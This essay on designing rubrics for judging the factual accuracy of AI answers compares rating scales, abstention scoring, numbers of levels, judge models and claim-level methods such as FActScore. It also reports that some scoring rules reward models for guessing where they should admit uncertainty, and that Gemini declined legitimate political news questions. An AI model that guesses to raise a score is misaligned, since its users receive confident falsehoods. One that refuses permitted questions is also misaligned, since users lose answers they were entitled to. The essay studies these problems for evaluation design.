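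Skipping claims that the rater can't check is risky because invented material is often unverifiable. Gemini quoted a description of Viktor Orbán as "Putin's bridgehead in the EU", but the cited source did not contain it. The phrase appears to be fabricated, but nobody can prove that no one ever used it. A rubric could count unverified quotations, and perhaps unverified statistics, as errors and still skip other claims that the rater can't check.

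Rao and Callison-Burch's software can also give partial credit for a "cannot assess" verdict, but raters may still disagree about when to use it. On a different criterion, how specific the answer was, the judge model chose "not applicable" for 16 responses. It was the reference label for nine, but only six responses were in both groups. The EBU's journalists chose the equivalent option for accuracy, "don't know", on only 41 of the 2,709 answers.

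### The labels on real scales

The scales in the following table all bear on whether a text is reliable, but they treat omissions and declined answers differently.

| Scale | Labels | Omissions | Declined answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact | True, mostly true, half true, barely true, false, pants on fire | No separate label | Not applicable |
| RMIT ABC Fact Check (simplified) | Positive, in-between, negative | No separate label | Not applicable |
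| Tow Center | Correct, correct but incomplete, partially incorrect, completely incorrect, not provided, crawler blocked | "Correct but incomplete" if the rest is right | "Not provided" |
| EBU and BBC | No issues, some issues, significant issues, don't know | Scored under context | Excluded |
| DISCERN (medical) | 1 (not addressed) to 5 (fully answered), on 16 questions | Lower score | No separate label |

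PolitiFact and RMIT ABC Fact Check are American and Australian fact-checkers that rate public statements, mostly by politicians. The labels above are from the datasets used for a crowd-worker experiment in *The Many Dimensions of Truthfulness* (Soprano, Roitero and colleagues, 2021). PolitiFact's labels are degrees of truth, so "half true" doesn't distinguish a statement that is half wrong from one that is wholly right but misleading. The Australian fact-checkers' original verdicts, such as "Checks Out", are far more varied, with up to 30 different ones in the sample of 60 statements. Reducing them to three levels discards whatever they conveyed about the type of fault.

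The Tow Center for Digital Journalism made its scale for a narrower task. As Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* reported in March 2025, the researchers gave eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address of each. They checked only whether the tool had identified the right article, publisher and address, so a wrong date did not affect the score.

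This scale distinguishes omissions from errors, which the fact-checkers' scales can't do. But its labels overlap. "Completely incorrect" covers answers in which all three attributes are wrong or missing, so a blank answer fits both that label and "not provided". "Crawler blocked" means that the publisher had told the company not to crawl its site, which describes access rather than accuracy. Perplexity Pro correctly identified nearly a third of the 90 excerpts from publishers that blocked it, and those answers also fit "correct". The raters presumably had some way to choose between overlapping labels, but another team would have to guess what it was.

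Medical researchers often use DISCERN, an instrument for judging written information about treatment choices. Whittaker and Sun (2025), in *Quality and readability of chatbot responses to patient questions*, found 42 studies that had applied it to chatbots. Raters score 16 questions from 1 to 5 and add up the scores, and a total of 51 to 62 counts as "good". Whittaker and Sun describe the scores as measuring coverage, with 1 for an answer that doesn't address an element, 3 for one that partly addresses it, and 5 for one that fully does. An answer can therefore rate as "good" with an average of about 3.2 per question, slightly above "partly".

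In 49 of the 86 tests in those studies, the answers were at least "good", but this doesn't show that they were factually accurate. A chatbot could cover every element of a treatment decision and give the wrong dose, and the scale as described has no obvious place to record that. Even if a rater took points off for the error, points from the other questions could easily make up for them. A rubric needs a separate criterion for dangerous mistakes, or a rule that such a mistake caps the total score.

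The EBU's scale is the closest of these to a general rubric for AI answers. It classifies issues according to their effect on the reader, and the journalists had worked examples of the difference between "some" and "significant" issues. Project teams also checked that every significant issue had clear evidence and was classified correctly. The study was the second round, following a BBC-only test of answers from December 2024. There seems to have been no third round by July 2026, when Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still gave the October 2025 figures.

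### One overall score or several dimensions

A designer who can't decide whether an omission is an error can score completeness separately. The EBU's results, given below as percentages of each assistant's answers, show how much a single score would have hidden.

| Assistant | Significant inaccuracy | Any inaccuracy | Significant sourcing issue | Significant context issue | Any significant issue |
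|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 20% | 51% | 24% | 10% | 36% |
| Copilot | 18% | 45% | 15% | 23% | 37% |
| Gemini | 14% | 50% | 72% | 13% | 76% |
| Perplexity | 16% | 46% | 15% | 10% | 30% |

Gemini had the lowest rate of significant inaccuracy but by far the highest rate of significant issues overall, because most of its answers had poor sources or none. Copilot's main weakness was context. The accuracy columns leave out misquotations, which the journalists rated separately. With those included, the four assistants barely differed on accuracy, with significant problems in 18% to 22% of their answers.

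Trends over time also depend on the dimension. When the EBU compared the BBC's ratings from both rounds, significant accuracy problems fell only from 31% to 25% of answers, while context problems fell from 22% to 13% and failures to separate opinion from fact fell from 12% to 3%. The samples were fairly small (362 and 237 answers), and some assistants were paid versions in the first round and free versions in the second.

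Soprano and colleagues took the idea of separate dimensions further. They had 200 American crowd workers rate 180 fact-checked statements, ten workers to a statement. Each worker gave an overall truthfulness score and then rated seven dimensions on a five-level scale from "completely disagree" to "completely agree":

- correctness
- neutrality
- comprehensibility
- precision
- completeness
- the speaker's trustworthiness
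- informativeness

Untrained raters who scored truthfulness in parts agreed very little, with Krippendorff's alpha between 0.02 and 0.08 across the dimensions. Every rater also gave a single score, so the study can't show whether splitting truthfulness made them more or less consistent than a single score alone would have.

Despite the low alpha, the workers' average overall scores rose with the experts' verdicts. If alpha roughly indicates one worker's reliability, the Spearman-Brown formula gives a ten-worker average a reliability between 0.17 and 0.47. That is high enough to show a trend across 180 statements, but too low to trust the score of any single statement.

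Soprano and colleagues conclude that the dimensions capture different things. Their main evidence is that some dimensions correlated much more strongly with overall truthfulness than others did. On the PolitiFact statements, the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.60 for the speaker's trustworthiness, 0.53 for completeness, 0.48 for neutrality, 0.43 for precision and 0.30 for comprehensibility. Noisy ratings would lower all of these correlations, so a correlation well below 1 doesn't prove that two dimensions are distinct. The spread from 0.30 to 0.60 is better evidence. But the experts rated only overall truthfulness, so there is no way to check whether the workers' completeness scores, for example, measured completeness.

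The high figure for trustworthiness is a little worrying because it may mean that workers judged a statement partly by who made it, or the reverse. An AI model's reputation could influence raters in the same way, so the EBU hid which assistant had written each answer.

A designer who wants to publish a single figure still has to combine the separate criteria. The EBU's headline figure was that 45% of answers had at least one significant issue of any kind. It would have been 81% if minor issues were included, and 20% if only significant accuracy issues were counted. Separate criteria therefore postpone the decision about what counts as an error, but they let readers who disagree with the designer recalculate the result.

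### When the model declines to answer

An "I don't know" reply contains no false claim but doesn't help the user. The EBU excluded refusals, which made almost no difference because there were only 17 among 3,113 questions. The same rule would have greatly changed the Tow Center's results, since Copilot declined more questions than it answered. The Tow Center also found that premium search tools gave more correct answers and more wrong ones than their free counterparts, mainly because they declined less often. The premium tools score higher than the free ones if a refusal counts as badly as a wrong answer, but may score lower if only wrong answers count against them.

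Three-way grading marks each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted, which separates wrong answers from unattempted ones. SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that OpenAI released in 2024, uses these grades, and SimpleQA Verified (2025) kept them. GAMUT (2026) makes a similar distinction within long answers. There are several ways to combine the three counts into a score.

Suppose a model faces 100 questions and gets 50 right, gets 20 wrong and declines 30. Its accuracy is 0.50 over all questions and $50/70 = 0.71$ over the ones it attempted. SimpleQA combines these two figures with a harmonic mean. With $C$ correct answers, $A$ attempts and $N$ questions, it is

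$$F = \frac{2C}{N + A} = \frac{100}{170} = 0.59.$$

Another option is to subtract wrong answers from correct ones, which gives 30 points. Now suppose the model guesses on the 30 questions it had declined and gets nine right.

| Measure | Declines 30 questions | Guesses on all 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct / wrong / declined | 50 / 20 / 30 | 59 / 41 / 0 |
| Accuracy on all questions | 0.50 | 0.59 |
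| Accuracy on attempted questions | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Correct minus wrong | 30 | 18 |

The model now gives about twice as many wrong answers. Its overall accuracy has improved, its harmonic mean has barely changed, and the other two measures have dropped sharply.

How confident a model must be for guessing to raise its score therefore depends on the measure. For accuracy on all questions, any chance of being right is enough. For accuracy on attempted questions, the guess's chance of being right has to exceed the model's current average, 71%. For correct minus wrong, the guess has to be more likely right than wrong. With the harmonic mean, a guess with probability $p$ of being right adds $2p$ to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator, so it raises the score whenever $p$ is greater than $F/2$. This threshold is 29% in this example and can never be more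 than 50%.

Designers can set how confident a model should be before it answers by changing the penalty for wrong answers. If a correct answer earns one point, a wrong one loses $w$ points, and an abstention scores zero, guessing raises the expected score only when the probability of being correct, $p$, is greater than $w/(1+w)$. A penalty of three points sets this threshold at 75%, which might suit questions about drug doses.

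These incentives matter because developers train and select models partly on such scores. The EBU study quotes OpenAI researchers, who argue that models guess because "training and evaluation procedures reward guessing over acknowledging uncertainty". It also cites NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, which found that chatbots left 31% of its news questions unanswered in August 2024 and none a year later. NewsGuard saw this change as a cause of the increase in false answers.

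The correct response to some questions is a refusal or an admission of ignorance. A BBC journalist complained that Gemini had filled a gap with explanation when the accurate answer was "we don't know". The Tow Center expected tools to decline when a publisher had blocked their access. But Gemini also declined questions about articles it was allowed to read, apparently because they were about politics, and the EBU's toolkit counts refusing a legitimate news question as a failure. A single "not attempted" grade doesn't distinguish justified refusals from unjustified ones. If the test includes questions with no known answer, the rubric should count declining them as correct.

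Rubrics also need a rule for hedged answers. In the Tow Center's test, ChatGPT misidentified 134 articles but signalled doubt in only 15 of its 200 responses. A grader could mark "it may be from the *Guardian*, but I'm not certain" as wrong or as declined. The choice affects every measure in the table except accuracy on all questions.

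## Choosing the number of levels

A rubric's designer has to decide how many levels of accuracy raters should distinguish, and the published advice conflicts. Brown University's teaching guide reports that graders became less consistent as the number of levels rose, whereas *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* cites studies in which people rated generated text more consistently on fine or continuous scales than on coarse ones. It also cites Preston and Colman (2000), whose title lists reliability, validity, discriminating power and respondents' preferences as things that might depend on the number of response categories. A scale could do well on one of these and badly on another.

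Some of the conflict may be only about statistics, since extra levels lower percent agreement but can raise quadratic weighted kappa.

### What extra levels can add at best

The earlier model, in which two raters' impressions of accuracy follow a bell curve, shows how large the benefit could be if both raters divide the curve at the same points into levels they use equally often. The table gives quadratic weighted kappa for two pairs of raters, one whose impressions correlate at 0.8 and one whose impressions correlate at only 0.12, which is typical of some crowd workers. The last column uses the Spearman-Brown formula to calculate how many of the weaker raters would be needed for their average score to have a reliability of 0.80.

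| Levels | Kappa if impressions correlate at 0.8 | Kappa if they correlate at 0.12 | Weaker raters needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.08 | 49 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.10 | 38 |
| 6 | 0.76 | 0.11 | 33 |
| 101 | 0.79 | 0.11 | 31 |

Six levels provide nearly all the benefit of a finer scale. For the weaker raters, the small rise from 0.08 to 0.11 means that each answer needs 16 fewer raters.

The model is biased toward fine scales because it assumes that raters can use every level and use it in the same way. Real raters probably can't tell an answer worth 63 from one worth 64, and they may disagree about how accurate an answer must be to score 60. Experiments are needed to show whether these problems cancel the benefit of a finer scale.

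### Three, six and 101 levels

The most direct experiment on factual accuracy is by Roitero, Soprano and colleagues (2020), in *Can The Crowd Identify Misinformation Objectively?* They used 180 statements by politicians, 120 from PolitiFact and 60 from RMIT ABC Fact Check, with equal numbers at each of the fact-checkers' levels. Ten workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, rated each statement on one of three scales:

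- three levels (negative, in-between, positive)
- PolitiFact's six levels, with "lie" in place of "pants on fire"
- a slider from 0 to 100, which has 101 levels

A different group of workers used each scale, about 600 people in all, so nobody's ratings on one scale could influence their ratings on another. Workers had to support every rating with a web page, which they found using a search engine that hid the fact-checkers' own sites.

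Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.066 and 0.131 on all three scales, for both the American and the Australian statements. Agreement was therefore far from acceptable even with three levels instead of 101. But the experiment couldn't have detected the modest benefit of finer scales, because for raters this inconsistent, the model above predicts a difference of about 0.02 between three levels and 101, much smaller than the spread of the results.

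Agreement with the fact-checkers was also similar on the three scales. Roitero and colleagues took pairs of statements that the fact-checkers had put at different levels and counted how often a worker put them in the same order as the fact-checkers had. To make the scales comparable, they left out pairs that the worker scored equally. This hides one advantage of a fine scale, which is that it lets workers rank more of the pairs. A worker who spreads scores evenly over three levels gives equal scores to about a third of all pairs, while one who spreads them evenly over 101 levels almost never does.

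The scales differed most clearly in how many workers failed the quality checks. To pass, a worker had to spend at least two seconds on each statement and score an obviously true statement higher than an obviously false one.

| Scale | Completed | Gave up | Failed the checks | Failures among those who didn't give up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 levels | 35% | 53% | 12% | 26% |
| 6 levels | 33% | 52% | 14% | 30% |
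| 101 levels | 25% | 53% | 22% | 47% |

Roitero and colleagues suggest that workers may have been slightly uncomfortable with the finest scale. That understates the result, because careless workers should pass the check on the two obvious statements more often with 101 levels. Someone who clicks at random puts the statements in the right order about a third of the time on three levels, where ties are common, and about half the time on 101. The slider may have caused some of the failures, since the other scales had labelled options.

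These failures also affect how to interpret the alphas, which come only from workers who passed. The screening removed nearly twice as large a share of workers on the 101-level scale. If those removed were mostly careless, the 101-level scale reached the same low agreement only with a more select group of workers.

Many of those who passed didn't use the whole scale. On the slider, 35% of scores were multiples of ten, and 23% were exactly 0, 50 or 100, so a three-level scale could have recorded them.

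Roitero and colleagues also correlated the ten-worker averages from different scales. The correlations were about 0.55 to 0.6 for the PolitiFact statements and 0.35 to 0.5 for the Australian ones, which they take as a sign that people judge the same statement differently on different scales. They may be right, but noise alone would explain the figures. With an alpha of 0.066 to 0.131, the Spearman-Brown formula gives a ten-worker average a reliability of 0.41 to 0.60, so two groups of ten using the *same* scale should correlate at about that level.

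### Merging the levels afterwards

The introduction to the 2020 study reports that the crowd's ratings correlate well with the experts' once the researchers aggregate the ratings and merge truthfulness levels. However, merging the levels did not make the workers agree with one another.

Roitero and colleagues tried merging the workers' own ratings into fewer levels. There are ten ways to cut six ordered levels into three, 4,950 ways to cut 101 into three, and about 75 million ways to cut 101 into six, of which they tested a sample. Alpha stayed between 0 and 0.15 for every cut they tried.

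In the earlier example of 100 answers, merging two levels could raise kappa sharply because most of the disagreements were between those two levels. When people disagree all along the scale, as these workers did, merging any two adjacent levels removes too little of the disagreement to raise kappa much.

Merging the fact-checkers' labels did help. With PolitiFact's six levels kept separate, the workers' average scores never differed significantly between adjacent levels, and even "pants on fire" and "true" differed significantly in only four of six tests. Roitero and colleagues then merged the lower three levels into one group and the upper three into another, and the two groups differed significantly in every test. With three groups of two levels, the lowest and highest groups always differed significantly, but adjacent groups did so in only eight of 24 tests.

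This improvement came from an easier test, since the workers' scores were the same as before. The two-group test compares 60 statements with 60 others, and the groups are on average three levels apart, instead of comparing 20 statements with 20 others one level away. The result is still useful to someone who only needs to separate mostly true statements from mostly false ones, but it doesn't support choosing a two-level scale over a six-level one, because nobody rated anything on two levels.

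Later work by the same researchers, including a study of COVID-19 misinformation, groups the experts' levels similarly, so the same caution applies.

The number of levels also matters for how ratings are combined. With few levels, a median discards much of the information in a panel's ratings. Suppose four of ten workers rate a statement "pants on fire" (0) and six rate it "false" (1), while six rate another statement "false" and four rate it "true" (5). The median is 1 for both statements, but the means are 0.6 and 2.6. Strictly speaking, a mean is not justified for ordered labels, because it assumes that the levels are equally far apart. But when Roitero and colleagues tried the mean, the median and the most common rating, the mean matched the experts' ratings best.

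### Letting raters use any positive number

Magnitude estimation is the extreme case of a fine-grained scale, because raters may give any number above zero. A stimulus that seems twice as strong as another is supposed to get twice the number. Psychologists developed the method for sensations such as loudness, and it's less obvious what it would mean for one statement to be twice as true as another.

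*The Magnitude of Truth* (Soprano, Tapu and colleagues, 2025) tested magnitude estimation on 120 PolitiFact statements, again with ten workers for each. The 200 workers practised by estimating the lengths of three lines. The study compared their ratings with six-level ratings of the same statements from a 2024 study with the same design. Both studies recruited workers through Prolific, which has a better record for data quality than Mechanical Turk.

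The workers largely used the method like a familiar scale. About 84% of their numbers were between 1 and 100, and a third were multiples of five. Soprano and colleagues then rescaled each worker's numbers so that the lowest became 0 and the highest 5. This preserves the relative size of the gaps between a worker's numbers but not the ratios between the numbers themselves, which the method was meant to capture.

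| Measure | Six levels | Any positive number |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among workers (alpha) | 0.22 to 0.29 | 0.10 to 0.15 |
| One worker: correct on six levels | 29% | 24% |
| One worker: correct on two levels | 65% | 63% |
| One worker: average error, in levels | 1.35 | 1.66 |
| Panel of ten: correct on six levels | 37% | 32% |
| Panel of ten: correct on two levels | 83% | 80% |
| Panel of ten: average error, in levels | 0.97 | 0.97 |
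| Panel of ten: agreement with experts (alpha) | 0.61 | 0.63 |

Agreement among workers is given as a range because it was calculated in two ways. Alpha was about half as high with free numbers as with ordered labels, though the two columns are not strictly comparable because alpha measures distance differently for ordered labels and for ratios. Individual workers were also less accurate with free numbers, but panels of ten were about equally accurate with either scale.

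Soprano and colleagues drew random samples of the ratings to see how this depended on panel size. With one to three workers per statement, ratings on the six-level scale agreed significantly better with the experts. With four or more, the scales did not differ significantly, and going from seven to ten workers did not significantly improve agreement on either scale. One would expect this if free numbers mainly add noise, since noise averages out in larger panels. A comparison of scales based on large panels is therefore of little use to a project that has one rater for each answer.

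The result for free numbers also depended on how the researchers combined them. They gave more weight to workers who agreed with others, because this method matched the experts best overall. With a plain average, agreement with the experts was 0.53 instead of 0.63. Choosing the method by its results on the same statements probably makes it look slightly better than it is.

Comparing the two crowd experiments suggests that the scale is not the main influence on agreement. With six levels, alpha was at least 0.22 for the Prolific workers but no higher than 0.131 for the Mechanical Turk workers. This gap is larger than any that Roitero and colleagues found between three, six and 101 levels. The two experiments also used different statements, so the recruitment platform may not fully explain the gap.

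The 2025 study also provides evidence about which levels to merge. When workers could use any number, their average scores for "pants on fire", "false" and "mostly false" were statistically indistinguishable, as were those for "half true", "mostly true" and "true". On the six-level scale, "half true" differed from the two levels above it but not from "mostly false". "Half true" was therefore grouped with the truer levels on one scale and with a false level on the other. Soprano and colleagues propose keeping "half true" separate and merging the three levels below it and the two above. That seems better than merging in equal pairs, which combines "half true" with "mostly false" only because they are adjacent. However, the researchers found this grouping in the same data they used to support it, so it needs to be tested on new statements.

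### Numeric ranges for judge models

*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* compared scoring scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. Twelve graduate students scored the same 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks, on all three scales, with about a week or more between sessions. Six language models also scored the items. The table gives the intraclass correlation (ICC) between the students' and the models' average scores.

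| Items | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 150 | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| TruthfulQA (truthfulness of answers) | 0.565 | 0.404 | 0.476 |
| SummEval (quality of summaries) | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| MT-Bench (quality of general answers) | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |
| MoralChoice (moral decisions) | 0.891 | 0.843 | 0.857 |
| ToxiGen (toxicity) | 0.862 | 0.832 | 0.834 |
| STS-B (similarity of sentences) | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |

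The study recommends a 0–5 scale, which did best overall and on four of the six benchmarks. But this isn't evidence for having few levels, because the study changed only the numbers at the ends of the scale and let raters give fractions on every range. A rater using one decimal place has 51 possible scores from 0 to 5, more than the 11 whole numbers from 0 to 10.

The order of the results doesn't suggest that coarser scales are better, either. If they were, 0–10 should come between 0–5 and 0–100, but it came last on five of the six benchmarks. The students' own scores may explain why. The reliability of the six men's average fell from 0.904 on 0–5 to 0.836 on 0–10, then rose to 0.898 on 0–100, while the six women's hardly changed between 0–5 and 0–10 (0.933 and 0.932). The men's agreement with the models also dropped much further on 0–10 than the women's did. With only six people in each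 group, one or two who used the 0–10 range unusually could have caused most of the dip, and another twelve students might not reproduce it.

TruthfulQA is the benchmark closest to factual accuracy, and its differences look large. They rest on 25 items, though. A 95% confidence interval around the 0.565 would run very roughly from 0.2 to 0.8, which easily includes the other two figures. (Because the items were the same each time, a direct test of the differences would be somewhat more precise.)

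The TruthfulQA instructions had problems that no numeric range could fix. Raters had to give one number for factual accuracy, completeness, avoidance of misconceptions and overall truthfulness. The instructions didn't describe any of the levels or supply a correct answer. For one item, which attributed a quotation to the novelist Michael Cunningham, the students averaged 3.07 out of 5 while the models averaged zero. A score near the middle is a natural way for a rater who doesn't know who wrote a sentence to express doubt, but it could also mean that the answer is half right.

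The choice of model affected agreement with the students' average much more than the choice of range. On 0–5, GPT-4o's ICC with that average was 0.22 higher than Mistral 7B's, whereas none of the six models' ICCs varied by more than about 0.07 across the three ranges. The ICC was 0.816 on 0–5 and 0.810 on 0–100 for GPT-4o, 0.782 and 0.784 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 0.744 on both for Llama 3.3. Mistral 7B did better on 0–100 (0.643) than on 0–5 (0.596).

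Changing the range can still change a judge's scores. After the researchers converted all scores to a common range, a model's three scores for the same moral decision agreed closely, with an average ICC of 0.958 across models. On MT-Bench, the average was 0.740, and Mistral 7B's ICC was 0.479. Some of this inconsistency would have appeared even on a single scale, because the models ran at a setting that makes their output vary from run to run. But it would still be unwise to compare an average of 3.9 out of 5 from one evaluation with 78 out of 100 from another, even if both used the same judge.

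### Two verdicts or three

Rubrics with many narrow criteria usually offer only two or three verdicts on each. Two studies compared these options for judge models, and both report much better agreement with people when the models choose between two verdicts.

The first is by Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RESEARCHRUBRICS*, a benchmark for deep research agents, which are AI systems that search the web over many steps and write long reports. It has 101 requests and 2,593 criteria, all written by people, with 20 to 43 criteria for each request. The criteria cover factual grounding along with reasoning, completeness and clarity. Each has a weight between −5 and 5, and the negative weights are for faults such as false statements. A judge model marks each criterion satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied. The score is

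$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i m_i}{\sum_{w_i > 0} w_i},$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of criterion $i$ and $m_i$ is 1, 0.5 or 0 for the three verdicts.

To check the judges, nine people marked 303 reports from three systems. Macro F1 between the people and the judges was 0.53 to 0.57 with three verdicts and 0.72 to 0.76 with two verdicts. Sharma and colleagues conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity without making the scores better at distinguishing between reports.

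In *DRBench Pro*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in another benchmark for deep research agents. It has 144 requests and 44,102 criteria, which a language model generated from linked Wikipedia articles. Each criterion is whether a report covers the relationship between two subjects, so the benchmark tests coverage, not accuracy. The comparison with human-reviewed labels used 3,695 judgements on 12 reports.

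Both studies collected three-way verdicts and counted "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied"; neither collected two-way verdicts. All of the improvement therefore comes from relabelling, and some of it comes from how macro F1 is calculated. If a judge guesses at random but uses each level as often as people do, its F1 for each level equals the share of items at that level. Macro F1 is the average of these scores. Because the shares add up to 1, merging three levels into two raises the judge's macro F1 from 1/3 to 1/2, or by 17 points.

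The table adjusts for this by showing how far each judge got from the guessing score towards a perfect 1. The figures for Sharma and colleagues are averages over the three systems.

| Study and judge | Macro F1, three verdicts | Macro F1, two verdicts | Progress beyond guessing, three | Progress beyond guessing, two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues: GPT-5 | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.32 | 0.45 |
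| Sharma and colleagues: Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.29 | 0.47 |
| Sharma and colleagues: Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| Huang and colleagues: Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Huang and colleagues: Qwen 3.8 Max | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| Huang and colleagues: DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.45 | 0.73 |

Some improvement remains for every judge. It probably comes from the middle verdict, which macro F1 weights heavily. In ResearchRubrics, the systems' scores fell by 6 to 8 points when partial credit was removed, which implies that "partially satisfied" verdicts accounted for only about 12% to 16% of the available weight (after subtracting those on negative criteria). Yet the middle verdict counts for a third of the three-level macro F1. If the judges had an F1 of 0.70 on each of the other two verdicts, an F1 of about 0.24 on this one would lower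 the average to the reported 0.55.

People and judges seem to disagree a lot about what counts as partial, and merging "partially" with "not satisfied" hides their disagreements between those two verdicts. The merged figures might therefore overstate the agreement that a real two-verdict rubric would get. A hesitant rater with three verdicts can choose the middle one, which the researchers' rule counts as a "no", whereas raters with only two must settle borderline cases themselves, and some will say yes where others say no. Testing this would require a new round of rating on the same reports.

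Of the three judges that Huang and colleagues tested, DeepSeek V4 Pro was clearly the worst with three verdicts, but it overtook Qwen 3.8 Max when partial coverage and no coverage were merged into one verdict. It must have been fairly good at recognising when a report fully covered a point, and poor at telling partial coverage from none. A team choosing between those two judges would choose differently depending on whether its rubric gave partial credit.

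The kind of criterion seems to matter at least as much as the number of verdicts. As a judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a higher macro F1 with three verdicts on DRBench Pro (0.81) than with two on ResearchRubrics (0.74), even though guessing scores lower with three. A plausible reason is that a judge can more easily decide whether a report mentions a particular relationship than whether, for example, it draws several sources together. However, the two studies also used different reports and human labels.

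Merging verdicts can also change what a score rewards. Counting "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied" is strict when a criterion describes a merit but lenient when it describes a fault. Suppose a report earns 12 of 20 possible points, and a criterion worth −5 penalizes misstating an important figure. The report gives the figure once correctly and once wrongly, so the judge marks the criterion as partially satisfied. With three verdicts, the report scores $(12 - 2.5)/20 \approx 0.48$. With two, the penalty disappears and the score rises to 0.60. For negative criteria, a rubric for factual accuracy should probably count "partially satisfied" as "satisfied", so that a partial error counts as an error.

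The choice of two or three verdicts made no difference to the order of the three systems in ResearchRubrics.

| System | Three verdicts | Two verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research | 67.7% | 61.5% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 66.4% | 59.7% |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 56.6% | 48.7% |

This is mildly reassuring, but it's a weak test. Perplexity's system was so far behind that it would rank last under almost any scoring rule, which leaves only one close comparison.

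### When a middle level is worth having

Each system's score in ResearchRubrics combines 2,593 verdicts. A system that half-meets many criteria will probably fall just short on some and just pass others, so its average can still reflect partial success. Even a single report gets about 26 verdicts, so its score can move in steps of around four percentage points if the weights are equal. Partial credit on each criterion adds little to that. By contrast, a holistic rubric with one rater gives each answer a single verdict, so with two levels it can't separate an answer with one wrong date from one that is wrong throughout.

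Averaging scores from several raters can also make up for a coarse scale. Ten people who each answer yes or no can produce 11 different averages. But ten runs of one judge model will often all give the same verdict, and then the average is no finer than the result of a single run.

The Port Ansel answer shows that fewer levels do not always increase agreement. On the five-level scale, rater A gave it a 4 (mostly accurate) and rater B gave it a 2 (mostly inaccurate). On a three-level scale of "inaccurate, partly accurate, accurate", both would probably have chosen the middle level. On a two-level scale, A would probably have called the answer accurate and B inaccurate. Each rater's opinion of the answer is the same in all three cases. Agreement on the three-level scale would also tell us little about the answer's accuracy, because "partly accurate" covers everything from an answer with one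 small error to an answer that gets only one date right.

A middle level is easier to defend if it names a specific kind of fault. "Partially satisfied" can mean that an answer left something out, got one detail wrong or was too vague to judge, so two raters who choose it may have different faults in mind. GAMUT avoids some of this ambiguity by having separate verdicts for missing and contradicted facts, whereas "somewhat accurate" could cover either.

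A designer who is unsure how many levels to use can reasonably collect the finer verdicts and merge them later, since middle verdicts can't be recovered if raters never gave them. Huang and colleagues' judge still gives three verdicts, which they keep on file, but they compute scores from two. Designers should decide how to merge the verdicts before looking at the agreement figures, because a team that tries every way of merging and reports the best one will usually find an improvement.

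## Scoring the whole answer, each sentence or each claim

A yes-or-no verdict is too crude for a whole answer but may be enough for a single claim. Sentences fall in between. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) had people check biographies written by ChatGPT. The average sentence contained 4.4 pieces of information, and about 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. A rubric that scores sentences must either fail these mixed sentences or add a "partly supported" level, which Min and colleagues avoided because raters may disagree about what it means. The last sentence of the Port Ansel answer is even harder to score because it combines a disputed claim about causes (e) with a value judgement (f).

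### From an answer to a score

Most claim-level methods follow roughly the same steps, and a language model can do any of them.

1. Split the answer into claims. The first Port Ansel sentence becomes (a), on the year, and (b), on the rate.
2. Rewrite each claim so that it makes sense alone. "The rise covered 40,000 workers" becomes "Port Ansel's 2021 minimum wage rise covered 40,000 workers".
3. Drop whatever evidence can't settle, such as (f).
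4. Search for evidence on each remaining claim.
5. Label each claim supported or unsupported.
6. Combine the labels into a score.

For FActScore, annotators corrected a language model's draft list of facts for each biography, and other annotators checked the facts against Wikipedia. Min and colleagues chose biographies because they contain few debatable statements, so there was little to filter out. Two people checked a tenth of the biographies, and their labels matched 88% to 96% of the time, depending on which model wrote the biography.

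SAFE (2024) extended the method beyond biographies. It searches Google instead of Wikipedia, rewrites vague references, and removes claims that seem irrelevant to the question. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) argued that it still extracted claims that nobody could check or would want to, such as "I am 1000% better" and "3.2 is a number". Their method, VeriScore, extracts only claims about a specific event or state. Three raters compared the two methods' lists of claims for uncheckable content and preferred VeriScore's 93% of the time. The comparison was a little unfair to SAFE, because Song and colleagues left out its relevance check to save money.

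*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) presents Claimify, which adds a test for ambiguity. For example, "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B" could mean that both companies did both things, or that each did one. If the context doesn't settle the meaning, Claimify drops the whole sentence, including any clear parts. This prevents the judge from checking a claim that the answer never made, but a model's vaguest errors may go unscored.

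Some later work tries to reduce the time and computation required. *VeriFastScore* (2025) calculates that VeriScore needs about 60 model calls and searches, and 100 seconds, for a typical answer of 14 sentences and 23 claims. According to *ElementCheck* (2026), FaStFact extracts claims from larger chunks of text and skips some searches when the judge model is already confident. Skipping searches presumably works best on well-known subjects. *ElementCheck* selects verifiable sentences and evaluates the elements within them.

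### Precision and F1 at K

For a response $y$ with a list of claims $A_y$, and a source $C$, Min and colleagues define factual precision as

$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{1}[a \text{ is supported by } C].$$

Each supported claim adds 1 to the sum, and any other claim adds 0. A model's FActScore is the average of $f(y)$ over the questions it answered, so refusals don't count. The definition assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, that all claims matter equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself.

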